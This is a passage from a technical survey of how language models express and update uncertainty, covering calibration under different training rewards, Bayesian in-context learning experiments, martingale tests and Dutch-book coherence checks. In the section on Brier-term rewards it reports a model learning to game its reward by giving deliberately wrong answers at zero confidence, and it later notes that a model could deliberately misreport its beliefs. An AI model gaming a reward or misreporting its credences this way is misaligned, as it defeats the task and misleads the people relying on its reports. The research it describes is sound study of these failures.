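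Calibration is a weaker requirement than Bayesian updating. In the coin example, a predictor that always gives heads a probability of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, since 70% of all tosses land heads, but it never updates on the tosses it has seen.

Supervised fine-tuning still uses log loss, so it could preserve calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The pretrained version and one fine-tuned on example answers were better calibrated than a third, which developers had further trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

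### Rewards for guessing and for approval

Reinforcement learning often gives a model 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A model with a 20% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.2 if it guesses and 0 if it says "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under such grading, whatever the model's credences. Claiming to be certain also doesn't lower a model's score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use right-or-wrong grading.

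Scoring models by accuracy can favor a less reliable model. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it answers nearly every question and gets more than three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini abstains more often and makes far fewer errors.

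They also told four leading models of 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) how much credit they would get for abstaining. If abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a correct answer, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% confident. If abstaining earns 90%, the model should be more than 90% confident. These rules create the same incentives as giving 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for abstaining, and deducting 3 or 9 points for an error. On that scale, all four models had negative scores at both levels, so they would have done better by never answering. This shows that the models were overconfident but doesn't identify the cause, since their training differs in many ways.

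Preference training rewards answers that people approve of. If those people can't check a claim, their approval depends partly on how the claim sounds, and a reward model trained on their choices can learn to score answers the same way. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, a 2025 paper on how models express uncertainty, describes evidence that reward models score plain statements above emphatic ones and give hedged statements negative scores. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites a finding that reward models often give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they are correct.

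Some of the distortion comes from the reward models. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), which isolates features such as style, reward models' preferences conflict with those of the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. The effect of preference training on calibration depends on how researchers measure confidence. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* notes that token probabilities become less calibrated after this training, but the confidence that models state as a number can become more calibrated.

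### Adding a Brier term to the reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give both an answer and a confidence q that the answer is right. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between q and that number. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

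If an answer has probability p of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence of p. That expected reward is p², so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions about supplied paragraphs, after removing some of the relevant paragraphs. To compute the calibration error in the table, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence, then averaged the gap between confidence and the share of correct answers across the groups.

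| Reward | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right or wrong, with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Right-or-wrong training reduced the calibration error on HotpotQA, but an error of 0.37 with 63% accuracy is what a model would get by reporting 100% confidence every time. On the other datasets, where accuracy barely changed, this training made calibration worse. The Brier term nearly eliminated the error on HotpotQA and roughly halved it elsewhere. The pretrained model's large error is compatible with Nakkiran and colleagues' results, because they measured how often a model gave each answer, while here the model had to output its confidence as a number.

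The Brier term would not work alone, because a model could get a perfect Brier score by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. This is possible because the model chooses the answer here, whereas in pretraining its prediction has no effect on which token comes next in the document. Carr's handstand example has the same structure, since the student can be perfectly accurate by becoming certain of failure.

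Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, found that models learn to do this. They trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, with different rewards and measured its accuracy on a similar version of HotpotQA:

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Right or wrong, with Brier term | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
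| Right or wrong, with doubled Brier term | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier term only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled term, the expected reward for an honest answer is 2p² − p, which is negative if p is below one half. The model then earns more reward by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0. Its accuracy fell proportionally most on the hard questions. The doubled term made almost no difference on one set of math problems and reduced accuracy to nearly zero on another. By the end of training under rewards of this kind, the model sometimes just answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

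## In-context learning tested against exact Bayesian predictions

The predictor with the lowest possible average log loss conditionalizes on its context, but training might not find that predictor. To check whether it does, researchers need problems whose correct posterior they can calculate, which excludes ordinary text because its prior is unknown. They have therefore trained small networks on artificial problems with exact answers and given general language models simple data such as coin tosses.

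### Small networks on problems with exact answers

Agarwal and colleagues call their artificial problems "Bayesian wind tunnels". In the simplest, each sequence comes from a new random one-to-one matching of 20 inputs to 20 outputs. The network receives the pairs one at a time and predicts the output for each new input. After five pairs, 15 outputs remain, and a conditionalizer gives each a probability of 1/15. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible matchings, too many for a network to memorize.

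To compare the network with a conditionalizer, they used entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals log₂ N bits when N outcomes are equally likely. After five pairs, the correct entropy is log₂ 15, or 3.91 bits. A transformer with 2.67 million weights had an average error of 0.003 bits on 2,000 new matchings. Two different distributions can have the same entropy, so they also measured the KL divergence between the network's predictions and the exact posterior. The divergence was only about 0.0008 nats (the unit of log loss with natural logarithms).

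Another problem involves a hidden state that moves at random among five values and produces a symbol at each step. The start of the sequence gives the probabilities of the moves and symbols, and an exact answer requires updating the probability of every state after each symbol. The average error was 0.000075 bits on sequences of 20 symbols, the length used in training. It rose to 0.013 bits for 30 symbols and 0.029 for 50. The gradual increase suggests that the network had learned a step it could repeat, not just a calculation for 20 positions.

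Transformers use attention, which lets the computation at one position draw on relevant earlier positions. A plain feedforward network of the same size, which has no attention, failed on both problems. But two other designs without attention, LSTM and Mamba, succeeded on some problems. Both read a sequence in order and keep a running memory of it, and in Mamba what stays in that memory depends more on the current input. The table adds a recall problem, in which the network sees 16 pairs of symbols and must then give the partner of any symbol it is shown. The transformer in this comparison was less specialized for the hidden-state problem, so its error is larger than the one above.

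| Network | Matching: entropy error | Hidden state: entropy error | Recall: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 bits | 0.049 bits | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 bits | 0.024 bits | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 bits | 0.411 bits | 0.5% |
| Plain feedforward | 1.85 bits | 0.40 bits | chance level |

Agarwal and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing inference into three operations. *Accumulation* combines evidence about something fixed, such as a matching. *Transport* carries probabilities forward when the hidden state changes. *Binding* retrieves an earlier item by its content. In their experiments, only the transformer performed all three, but they note that a different training method might narrow the gaps.

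These networks were trained on sequences from the same random process that produced the test sequences, so the training data supplied the right prior and likelihoods. The results show that a transformer can do these Bayesian calculations almost exactly, and that ordinary training with log loss can find the weights to do so. A model trained on general text may still not do the same when someone gives it evidence about, for example, a medical diagnosis.

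### Choosing between kinds of rule

In the matching problem, every sequence follows an arbitrary matching, so the network doesn't have to infer the kind of rule. Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, tested whether networks can also infer which kind of rule a sequence follows. Half of their sequences came from an arbitrary matching of the numbers 0 to 15, and half from a rotation, which adds a fixed amount to every number and wraps around after 15.

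Suppose the first pair is 3 → 7. Both kinds of rule give this a probability of 1/16, so it doesn't favor either. If the next pair is 10 → 14, the rotation that fits the first pair gives it a probability of 1, while an arbitrary matching gives it 1/15. The likelihood ratio is 15 and the posterior for a rotation is 15/16, or 0.94. A third pair that fits raises the ratio to 15 × 14 = 210 and the posterior to 0.995.

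A transformer with 2.8 million weights had an average entropy error of 0.12 bits on this problem. The researchers then replaced the numbers with symbols whose meanings changed from sequence to sequence, and began each sequence with a key to the symbols' order. This makes no difference to a conditionalizer who can read the key, but the network's error rose to 1.28 bits. A network 112 times as large had an error of 1.17 bits. When the arbitrary symbols kept the same meanings in every sequence, the error was 0.009 bits.

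A separate network learned to read the key perfectly, so reading it was not the obstacle. But a network that had to read the key and then add a number was right only 18.6% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing.

Rules that need no arithmetic were easier. In one kind, the symbols swap in pairs, so if 3 goes to 7 then 7 goes to 3. A network can detect this by checking whether a pair has appeared in reverse, and errors were about 0.01 bits with either numbers or changing symbols. The networks failed on rules that multiply a number and then add another, even when the numbers kept their meanings. Errors were about 1.1 bits for networks of 2.8 million and 25 million weights. A network can therefore be almost perfectly Bayesian on one problem and fail on another that looks only slightly harder. Conditionalizing requires calculating likelihoods, and a network has to learn how to do this in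 training for each kind of rule.

Dalal and colleagues also gave the swapping problem to five general models from 2024 and 2025. All became less uncertain as evidence accumulated, but their entropy errors were between 0.55 and 1.07 bits. GPT-4o's implied posterior for the swapping rule was off by 0.18 on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 0.50. These figures are rough because the researchers could see only the five most probable tokens for some models and estimated the others' predictions from 20 samples. The models also had no special training on the problem. In a small test with one prompt, GPT-4o's next-token probabilities favored the correct answer 21.4% of the time, but the model gave that answer only 9.0% of the time after reasoning step by step.

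Earlier work had found that the variety of training tasks also matters. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) describes transformers trained to predict numbers from examples, with every training sequence drawn from a fixed collection of tasks. With up to about 64 tasks, a network's errors closely matched those of a conditionalizer whose prior covered only those tasks, and the network could not solve new ones. With a large enough collection, the network departed from that conditionalizer and solved new tasks. For small networks the change came at roughly 2,900 tasks, and beyond that point they learned much like networks trained on an endless supply of new tasks. So "non-Bayesian" in the title means non-Bayesian relative to a prior confined to the training tasks, and the same predictions may be close to those of a conditionalizer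 with a broader prior.

### Coin tosses in general language models

Suppose a coin has an unknown but fixed bias, and every bias is equally likely beforehand. After h heads in t tosses, a conditionalizer's probability for heads on the next toss is (h + 1)/(t + 2). With 75 heads in 100 tosses this is 76/102, or about 0.75.

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, compared small open models such as Llama-3.1-8B with exact Bayesian predictions. They used prompts such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on" and measured the probabilities each model gave to "heads" and "tails". Every model favored heads. Models without instruction tuning mostly kept giving heads a probability of 60% to 80%, even when the prompt stated how often the coin lands heads. Instruction-tuned models did slightly better.

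Listing actual tosses in the prompt worked better than stating the bias. Three tosses brought predictions noticeably closer to the true rate, although some error remained even after 100. Model size made no clear difference in a family of models with 70 million to 12 billion weights. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models' priors are poor but their updates are broadly Bayesian.

Another of their experiments complicates this conclusion. The first 50 tosses came from a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, and the next 50 from one that lands heads 25% of the time. A conditionalizer who assumed a single fixed bias would count all the tosses equally and end with an estimate near 0.5. The models adapted faster. The researchers fitted a rule that multiplies the weight of all earlier evidence by a factor γ at each new toss, where γ = 1 gives the ordinary Bayesian answer. The best-fitting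 values ranged from 0.31 for an instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B to 0.91 for an instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B. Under this rule, the total weight of all the tosses can never exceed that of 1/(1 − γ) tosses at full weight, which is about 1.4 tosses for the Gemma model and 11 for the Mistral model.

Discarding so much evidence would be a serious mistake for someone certain that the bias was fixed. But someone who thought the coin might change should give more weight to recent tosses, and in this experiment the coin did change. We therefore cannot tell from the fitted values whether the update was faulty or was a reasonable one that allowed for change.

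*BayesBench* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by keeping the coin's bias fixed for 100 tosses. The models' probabilities usually moved in the right direction, but smaller models' often stayed too close to 0.5, while larger models' often moved too far toward 0 or 1. The larger models could be overconfident, but all the models were prompted to predict the next toss by choosing heads or tails. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, always choosing heads gives the most correct predictions. A probability near 1 for the answer "heads" may therefore reflect the choice of answer rather than an estimate that the coin is almost certain to land heads.

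### The martingale test

All these comparisons require a particular Bayesian model of the data. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, looked for a property that every Bayesian model of a certain kind must have, whatever its prior. In their motivating example, a company is halfway through a drug trial with 100 patients. To decide whether to stop early, the company asks a language model to generate results for the remaining 50. The order of the patients carries no information, so the model's predictions should not depend on it.

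A predictor treats a sequence as exchangeable if it gives every reordering of the outcomes the same probability. Let D be the first n outcomes of a series of coin tosses. Swapping toss n + 1 with toss n + k cannot change the probability of the sequence, so

P(D, and toss n + 1 is heads) = P(D, and toss n + k is heads)

Dividing both sides by P(D) gives

P(toss n + 1 is heads, given D) = P(toss n + k is heads, given D)

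The left side is the predictor's current prediction. The right side is the average of the predictions it might make just before toss n + k, weighted by the probability it now assigns to each possible sequence of tosses in between. The average future prediction must therefore equal the current one, which is the martingale property.

The earlier example of an even mix of fair coins and coins that land heads 90% of the time illustrates this. After two heads, a conditionalizer gives a third head a probability of 0.806. A third head would raise the probability of heads on the fourth toss to 0.841, and a tail would lower it to 0.657. The weighted average of these two predictions is 0.806 × 0.841 + 0.194 × 0.657, which is again 0.806.

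Bruno de Finetti proved that any predictor treating an infinite sequence as exchangeable behaves like a conditionalizer with a prior over fixed chances. The martingale property follows from exchangeability but is weaker, so passing a test for it proves little. A predictor that always gives heads a probability of 0.7 would pass without learning anything from the data.

Falck and colleagues gave models some data and had them generate many continuations. If a model conditionalizes, the average outcome should stay the same along a continuation, and each outcome should be as strongly related to distant later outcomes as to the next one. They tested for both properties and compared the results with the range expected from a conditionalizer sampled in the same way. The models included Llama 2, Mistral 7B and OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though not every experiment used every model.

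| Data | Observed | Generated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins landing heads 30%, 50% or 70% of the time | 50 | 25 | Most models passed, but GPT-4 failed for two of the coins |
| The same coins | 50 | 100 | Failures were more frequent |
| Numbers from a bell curve centered on −1 | 100 | 50 | Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed |
| Text records of a symptom and a disease | 80 | 40 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models shown, both failed |

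As Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 saw more data, their different continuations became more alike, but more slowly than a conditionalizer's would.

Falck and colleagues concluded in 2024 that these results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. They had tried to make the test fair by concentrating on short continuations, because small departures from Bayesian behavior add up. If a model has a 1% chance of departing at each step, the chance of at least one departure is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100.

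Their results are good evidence that these models did not treat the data as exchangeable. But their claim that a model failing the test follows no reasonable notion of conditioning goes too far. Suppose a coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and has a 10% chance of switching between these rates before each toss. A person who knows this, and is sure that the last toss was at the 90% rate, should give heads a probability of 82% on the next toss but only 54% on the tenth toss from now. This person conditionalizes perfectly and still fails the test, because the order of tosses matters under their model of the coin.

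The martingale property in the ball-and-cups example concerned credences in one fixed proposition, such as "toss 60 will land heads". A language model's probabilities for whole texts satisfy that version automatically. The test instead compares predictions about different tosses, so a model that fails it may be conditioning correctly but starting from an unsuitable assumption about where the data come from. In the drug trial this would still be a serious fault, because the company knows that the patients' order is irrelevant and would get misleading forecasts.

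### What dependence on order costs

Language models need information about word order to distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". Transformers usually get it from positional encodings, which mark where each token is in the text. The same information can affect a model's predictions when it is given a list of coin tosses, even when the order of the tosses is irrelevant.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models are not exactly exchangeable, and ask how much log loss this costs. Suppose the Bayesian probability of heads is 0.8, and a model gives 0.7 when the past tosses appear in one order and 0.9 when they appear in another. The average of its predictions is exactly right. But using just one order has an expected extra log loss of 0.037 bits in the first case and 0.064 in the second, or 0.051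 on average. They prove a general formula for this:

average extra loss from using one order = extra loss of the order-averaged prediction + gain from averaging

In this example the order-averaged prediction has no extra loss, so all 0.051 bits come from using a single order. The formula also implies that a model whose predictions vary greatly with order cannot have a low average extra loss.

They tested two versions of Qwen2.5, with 7 billion and 14 billion weights, on random sequences of symbols. After 256 two-valued outcomes, like coin tosses, the models' expected extra loss was 0.020 bits for the smaller version and 0.011 for the larger. With four possible symbols it was 0.039 and 0.022 bits. (These figures mix 1% of an even spread into each prediction, to prevent huge penalties for probabilities near zero.)

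With this much data, predicting the observed frequencies gives almost the same results as conditionalizing, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether the models are Bayesian. Shorter sequences distinguish the two methods better. After only four observations of a four-valued symbol, a pure frequency rule assigns zero probability to any value that hasn't appeared. The smaller model, averaged over orders, assigned those values some probability, and its predictions were 0.76 bits closer to the Bayesian prediction than to the frequency rule. They were about as close to a rule that adds one to every count, but that rule is also Bayesian, with a uniform prior.

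The count of past outcomes also seems to affect the prediction directly. Chlon and colleagues copied internal activations associated with the count from one prompt into the computation for another. This moved the second prompt's prediction 85% to 88% of the way to the first's, while copying random activations had almost no effect.

Other experiments confirm that positional information causes much of the sensitivity to order. Restarting the position numbers at each example reduced the variance between orders about 21-fold, although it raised the smaller Qwen model's log loss slightly, from 0.616 to 0.636 nats. In a different task, where the first example had a special meaning, the same change raised the loss from 0.124 to 0.660. Order had no measurable effect on small transformers trained without positional encodings. This result follows from their design, because they also combined information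 from all positions in a way that ignored order.

Depending on order raises log loss more on some tasks than on others. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, averaging the smaller model's predictions over 16 orders of the worked examples lowered log loss by only 0.0023 nats, from 0.7235. On factual questions with several pieces of evidence, averaging over orders lowered it by 0.104 nats per token for the Qwen model and 0.010 for Llama-3.1-8B. Nobody knows the correct Bayesian predictions for these questions, so these figures measure only sensitivity to order.

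"Bayesian in expectation" therefore means that predictions averaged over different orders of the evidence are close to Bayesian ones in simple problems. An ordinary user, however, supplies the evidence in one order and gets the prediction for that order. The extra loss is still a more useful measure than pass or fail, and by that measure the models came close to conditionalizing on the coin tosses. But these experiments mostly test predictions from data supplied by the researchers, while Falck and colleagues had models continue from their own outputs, where small errors can build up.

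### Predictions conditioned on a model's own answers

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the martingale test to ordinary multiple-choice questions in *From Drift to Coherence*. They asked a model to write a long list of answers to the same question, choosing each one at random according to the probabilities it assigned to the options. Each prediction depends on the answers the model has already written, but those answers contain no new evidence about the question, so the predictions should not change on average.

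In Llama-3.1-8B they did change, mainly over the first five or so answers, then settled. Kim and colleagues reduced this drift by starting the list with "seed" answers, obtained by asking the model the question separately in the usual way, or by fine-tuning the model so that its early predictions matched the ones it would make later in the list. Combining the two methods worked best. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions with five options each.

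| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| List without seeds | 50.0% | 0.127 | 0.643 |
| List with five seeds | 78.0% | 0.197 | 0.432 |
| Fine-tuned, with five seeds | 77.0% | 0.067 | 0.330 |
| Asked directly | 78.0% | 0.107 | 0.345 |

Less drift did not always mean better calibration. Using five seeds made Llama's predictions more stable, but its calibration error rose from 0.127 to 0.197. Fine-tuning then reduced it to 0.067. For OLMo-3-7B on a short version of MMLU, fine-tuning instead raised the calibration error with five seeds from 0.151 to 0.299. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the martingale property is necessary for Bayesian prediction but doesn't guarantee accurate probabilities.

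The predictions could also stabilize because the model copies its earlier answers. Suppose a list contains three A's and two B's, and the model predicts the next answer from these proportions, giving A a probability of 3/5. If the next answer is A, the proportion of A's rises to 4/6, and if it is B, the proportion falls to 3/6. The expected proportion is 3/5 × 4/6 + 2/5 × 3/6 = 3/5, so pure copying satisfies the martingale property exactly. Copying could also explain why five seeds raised accuracy from 50% to 78%, because the seeds came from asking the model directly, which also gave 78% accuracy.

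## What counts as a model's degree of belief, and whether these beliefs cohere

Before criticizing a language model for incoherent credences, we have to decide which numbers are its credences. An elicited probability is a number that a researcher obtains from a model to use as the model's credence. The three main ways to obtain one often give different numbers.

### Asking, reading token probabilities and probing

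The simplest way to measure a model's degree of belief is to ask it for a probability and take the number in its reply. This works even if the developer keeps the model's internals private. But the model may produce "80%" because such numbers are common in similar text.

Researchers can instead read the probabilities the model gives to possible answers. Suppose the prompt is "Is it the case that X?", and the model gives a total probability of 0.45 to "yes" and other forms of assent, 0.15 to denial, and 0.40 to everything else. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, propose an account of credence that uses only these probabilities. Roughly, the credence in X is the probability of assent divided by the combined probability of assent and denial, in this case 0.45/0.60 = 0.75.

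A probe is a small classifier that turns a model's internal activations into a probability. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the formula

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations at one layer and one token, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The researcher chooses the weights w and the constant b by fitting them to examples in which the model's answer is known to be right or wrong.

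These labels come from outside the model, so a good probe may have learned something the model doesn't use. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) trained probes to predict, before a model answered a question, whether several of its sampled answers would disagree. In most of their tests of factual recall, a classifier given only the words of the question did as well as the probe.

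Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, compared two kinds of probability elicited from Qwen3.8-27B. Each of their 160 items had three possible labels, exactly one of them correct. For example, the labels for a pair of sentences might be that the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They asked separately whether the label was X and whether it was not X, and checked whether the two probabilities of "yes" summed to 1. They also tested Jev, a commercial model that outputs probabilities directly.

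| Elicited probability | Average distance of the sum from 1 | Average sum | Pairs with both answers on the same side of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, first token of the answer | 0.293 | 0.74 | 42% |
| Qwen, stated number | 0.122 | 1.05 | 12% |
| Jev | 0.064 | 1.05 | 7% |

Qwen's token probabilities favored "no" for both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs, but the probabilities it stated were slightly too high on average. The model therefore erred in opposite directions depending on how the researchers elicited the probability.

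A model's stated confidence can be far higher than its token probabilities. On hard exam questions that small models mostly got wrong, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found a gap of 25 to 60 percentage points. Stated confidence also isn't a simple report of those probabilities. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that activations just after the answer explained 38% of the variance in stated confidence beyond what token probabilities explained.

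It is hard to say which number best measures a model's degree of belief. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) describes earlier studies with conflicting results and shows that the ranking can depend on how researchers compare the numbers. Good calibration doesn't show which number is best either. Ghosh and colleagues found that stated confidence looked well calibrated because it stayed close to the overall share of correct answers, but it did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. It also barely correlated between slightly different prompts.

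### When a number expresses a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give four requirements for an internal state to count as a representation of belief:

- *Accuracy*: the state should tend to track the truth.
- *Coherence*: the beliefs it represents should fit together logically and probabilistically.
- *Uniformity*: the model should represent belief in the same way across different subjects.
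- *Use*: the state should guide what the model does.

"Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs" argues that neither accuracy nor coherence is enough alone, because many structures in a network are likely to be roughly coherent. A probe that merely detected the word "not" would give 0 to "Paris is in France" and 1 to "Paris is not in France". These sum to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should, but the probe doesn't track truth. The paper also proposes uniformity, meaning that the model represents truth in the same way across subjects, which would allow a probe fitted to one subject to reveal beliefs about another. A representation can meet each of these standards to a greater or lesser degree.

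*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) turns the requirement of use into two tests. The first is whether the stated probability contains all the information about the outcome that the model uses in its decisions. Suppose a model states a 30% probability of disease for many patients but diagnoses only some of them, and those patients turn out to be ill more often than the rest. The decisions then reflect information that the stated probability left out. The second test is whether higher stated probabilities go with choices that make more sense if the disease is present. Neither test requires the experimenter to know how the model values different outcomes.

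One study tested GPT-5 with minimal and high reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks, with 200 cases per task. In separate conversations, each model stated the probability of a condition and decided whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decisions contained information missing from the stated probabilities. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true condition by an average of only 5% to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek, compared with 15% for Llama. The decisions clearly moved in the right direction with the stated probability in nine combinations and clearly failed to in one.

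A model that passes both tests behaves as if it holds the stated belief, but Yamin and colleagues note that it could still be deliberately misreporting. They also checked whether the probabilities were coherent, and models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on the coherence check.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, looked for a single belief behind a model's answers to many questions. For each of 500 cases in three subjects, they asked 16 questions about the same uncertain fact, such as whether a patient had kidney disease. Some questions called for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. From some of the answers, they inferred one hidden number for each case and used it to predict the other answers. For the most capable models, these predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker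 models' answers were much less predictable.

This is good evidence that capable models have something that works like a credence in a proposition. But each hidden number concerned one proposition, so the experiment could not show whether credences in different propositions cohere.

### An argument that next-word predictors must be incoherent

Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that a language model's stated probabilities are bound to be incoherent because of how it selects its words. Suppose that A and B cannot both be true, and that the model divides its probability among three views of how likely they are:

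| View | Probability the model gives it | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| P2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| P3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Each view is coherent. When someone asks how likely A is, the model gives a probability of 0.4 to the answer "30%" and 0.3 to each of the other two answers. If it always outputs the most probable answer, it will say 30% for A and, in a new conversation, 40% for B. But P2 and P3 both assign 30% to "A or B", so that answer has a probability of 0.6. The model will therefore say 30% for "A or B", when coherence requires 70%, the sum of its answers for A and B.

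Someone could exploit this by selling the model a ticket that pays $100 if A is true for $30 and a similar ticket on B for $40, then buying a ticket on "A or B" from it for $30. The payouts cancel, so the model loses $40 whatever happens. Sampling answers according to their probabilities adds to the problem, because the model can then give contradictory answers to the same question.

A person unsure which view was right would average them. This gives 0.4 × 30% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.3 × 20% = 21% for A, 25% for B and 46% for "A or B", which is coherent. Goldstein's problem therefore arises when the model selects a single answer, even though the distribution over answers can be coherent. Goldstein accepts this but denies that the underlying probabilities are beliefs, because beliefs cause actions by combining with desires, whereas token probabilities determine the output directly. The resulting bets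 are also still incoherent.

The argument assumes that the model's token probabilities are consistent with the meaning of the questions, so that they all reflect the same three views. Qwen's first-token probabilities did not meet this condition. The probabilities for a statement and its negation often had a sum far from 1, and in those cases they were already incoherent before the model selected an answer.

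The argument also assumes that no view has more than half the probability. If P1 had a probability of 0.6, the most probable answer would always come from P1 and the answers would be coherent. Goldstein expects probabilities to stay spread out because training text is varied and training discourages extreme predictions. But many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and such a model could average the three views and then give nearly all its probability to "21%". Predicting one token at a time doesn't prevent this, so we need experiments to find out how coherent these models are.

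### Dutch books from stock forecasts

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured incoherence by the profit that a bookmaker could guarantee. They gave 15 models a stock's last 60 daily returns, scaled by their standard deviation, and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1. These ranges and their combinations define 14 events that are neither certain nor impossible. They asked each question in a separate session and repeated this for 100 stock-date pairs.

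In one case a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but they add up to 0.7833. A bookmaker who bets at these odds on each narrow range and against the wide one, with each bet paying a third of a dollar if it wins, is certain to gain (0.8167 − 0.7833)/3, or about 1.1 cents. The smallest equal change to all three probabilities that makes them coherent is also about 0.011, with the first two rising and the third falling.

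The average guaranteed profit per dollar staked ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less, with average squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Incoherence increased when the questions covered combinations of events, such as the returns of two stocks or of one stock on successive days.

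Goldstein's argument doesn't seem to explain GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence. When asked each question five times, the model gave the same answer every time for 95% of the questions. If no answer had a probability above one half, five identical answers would occur at most about 6% of the time. So the model consistently favored one answer to most questions, but those answers were incoherent with one another. Averaging the five answers reduced the incoherence only slightly.

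The wording of the prompt mattered much more. Andrews and Sarkar found that GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts became more coherent when the prompt stated how often past returns had fallen in each range, and less coherent when it told the model to count them itself or included a news headline about the company. Most of the irrelevant notes they tried, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way", also made the forecasts less coherent. Even "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" had a significant effect. Incoherence rose most, to around ten times its original level, when the prompt included a note that the person felt optimistic or the words "my gut says the probability is around 70%".

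The effect of the notes about coffee and the battery is clear evidence of a fault, because the notes have no bearing on stock returns. The gut feeling is a harder case. In one session it supports a probability of 70% that the return will fall in some range, and in another it supports 70% that it won't. Because the sessions contain different evidence, someone who gave the person's opinion some weight could reasonably raise both probabilities. Part of the measured incoherence may therefore be a response to the opinion, which would be unreasonable only if the model gave the opinion too much weight.

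### The law of total probability

The stock experiment tested simple relations between events. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested a relation that requires more reasoning, the law of total probability:

P(X) = the sum, over each possibility z, of P(z) × P(X given z)

In one item, several sources with different track records report on whether a textile plant will close. One of them, the Gazette, is either careful or careless, and the probability that it is careful, based on the figures in the prompt, is 0.258. The probability that the plant closes is 0.114 if the Gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash asked the model for each of these numbers in a separate conversation, then compared its direct answer for the overall probability with the value calculated from its other answers.

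Seven leading models answered the same 1,590 prompts. The table gives the average gap between the two figures in log odds, where a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near a probability of 50%. To find how much incoherence was stable, Potash also asked some questions in three wordings and estimated the typical gap that remained after allowing for random variation between wordings.

| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Average error of the direct answer | Reasoning tokens per answer |
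|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 16,900 |
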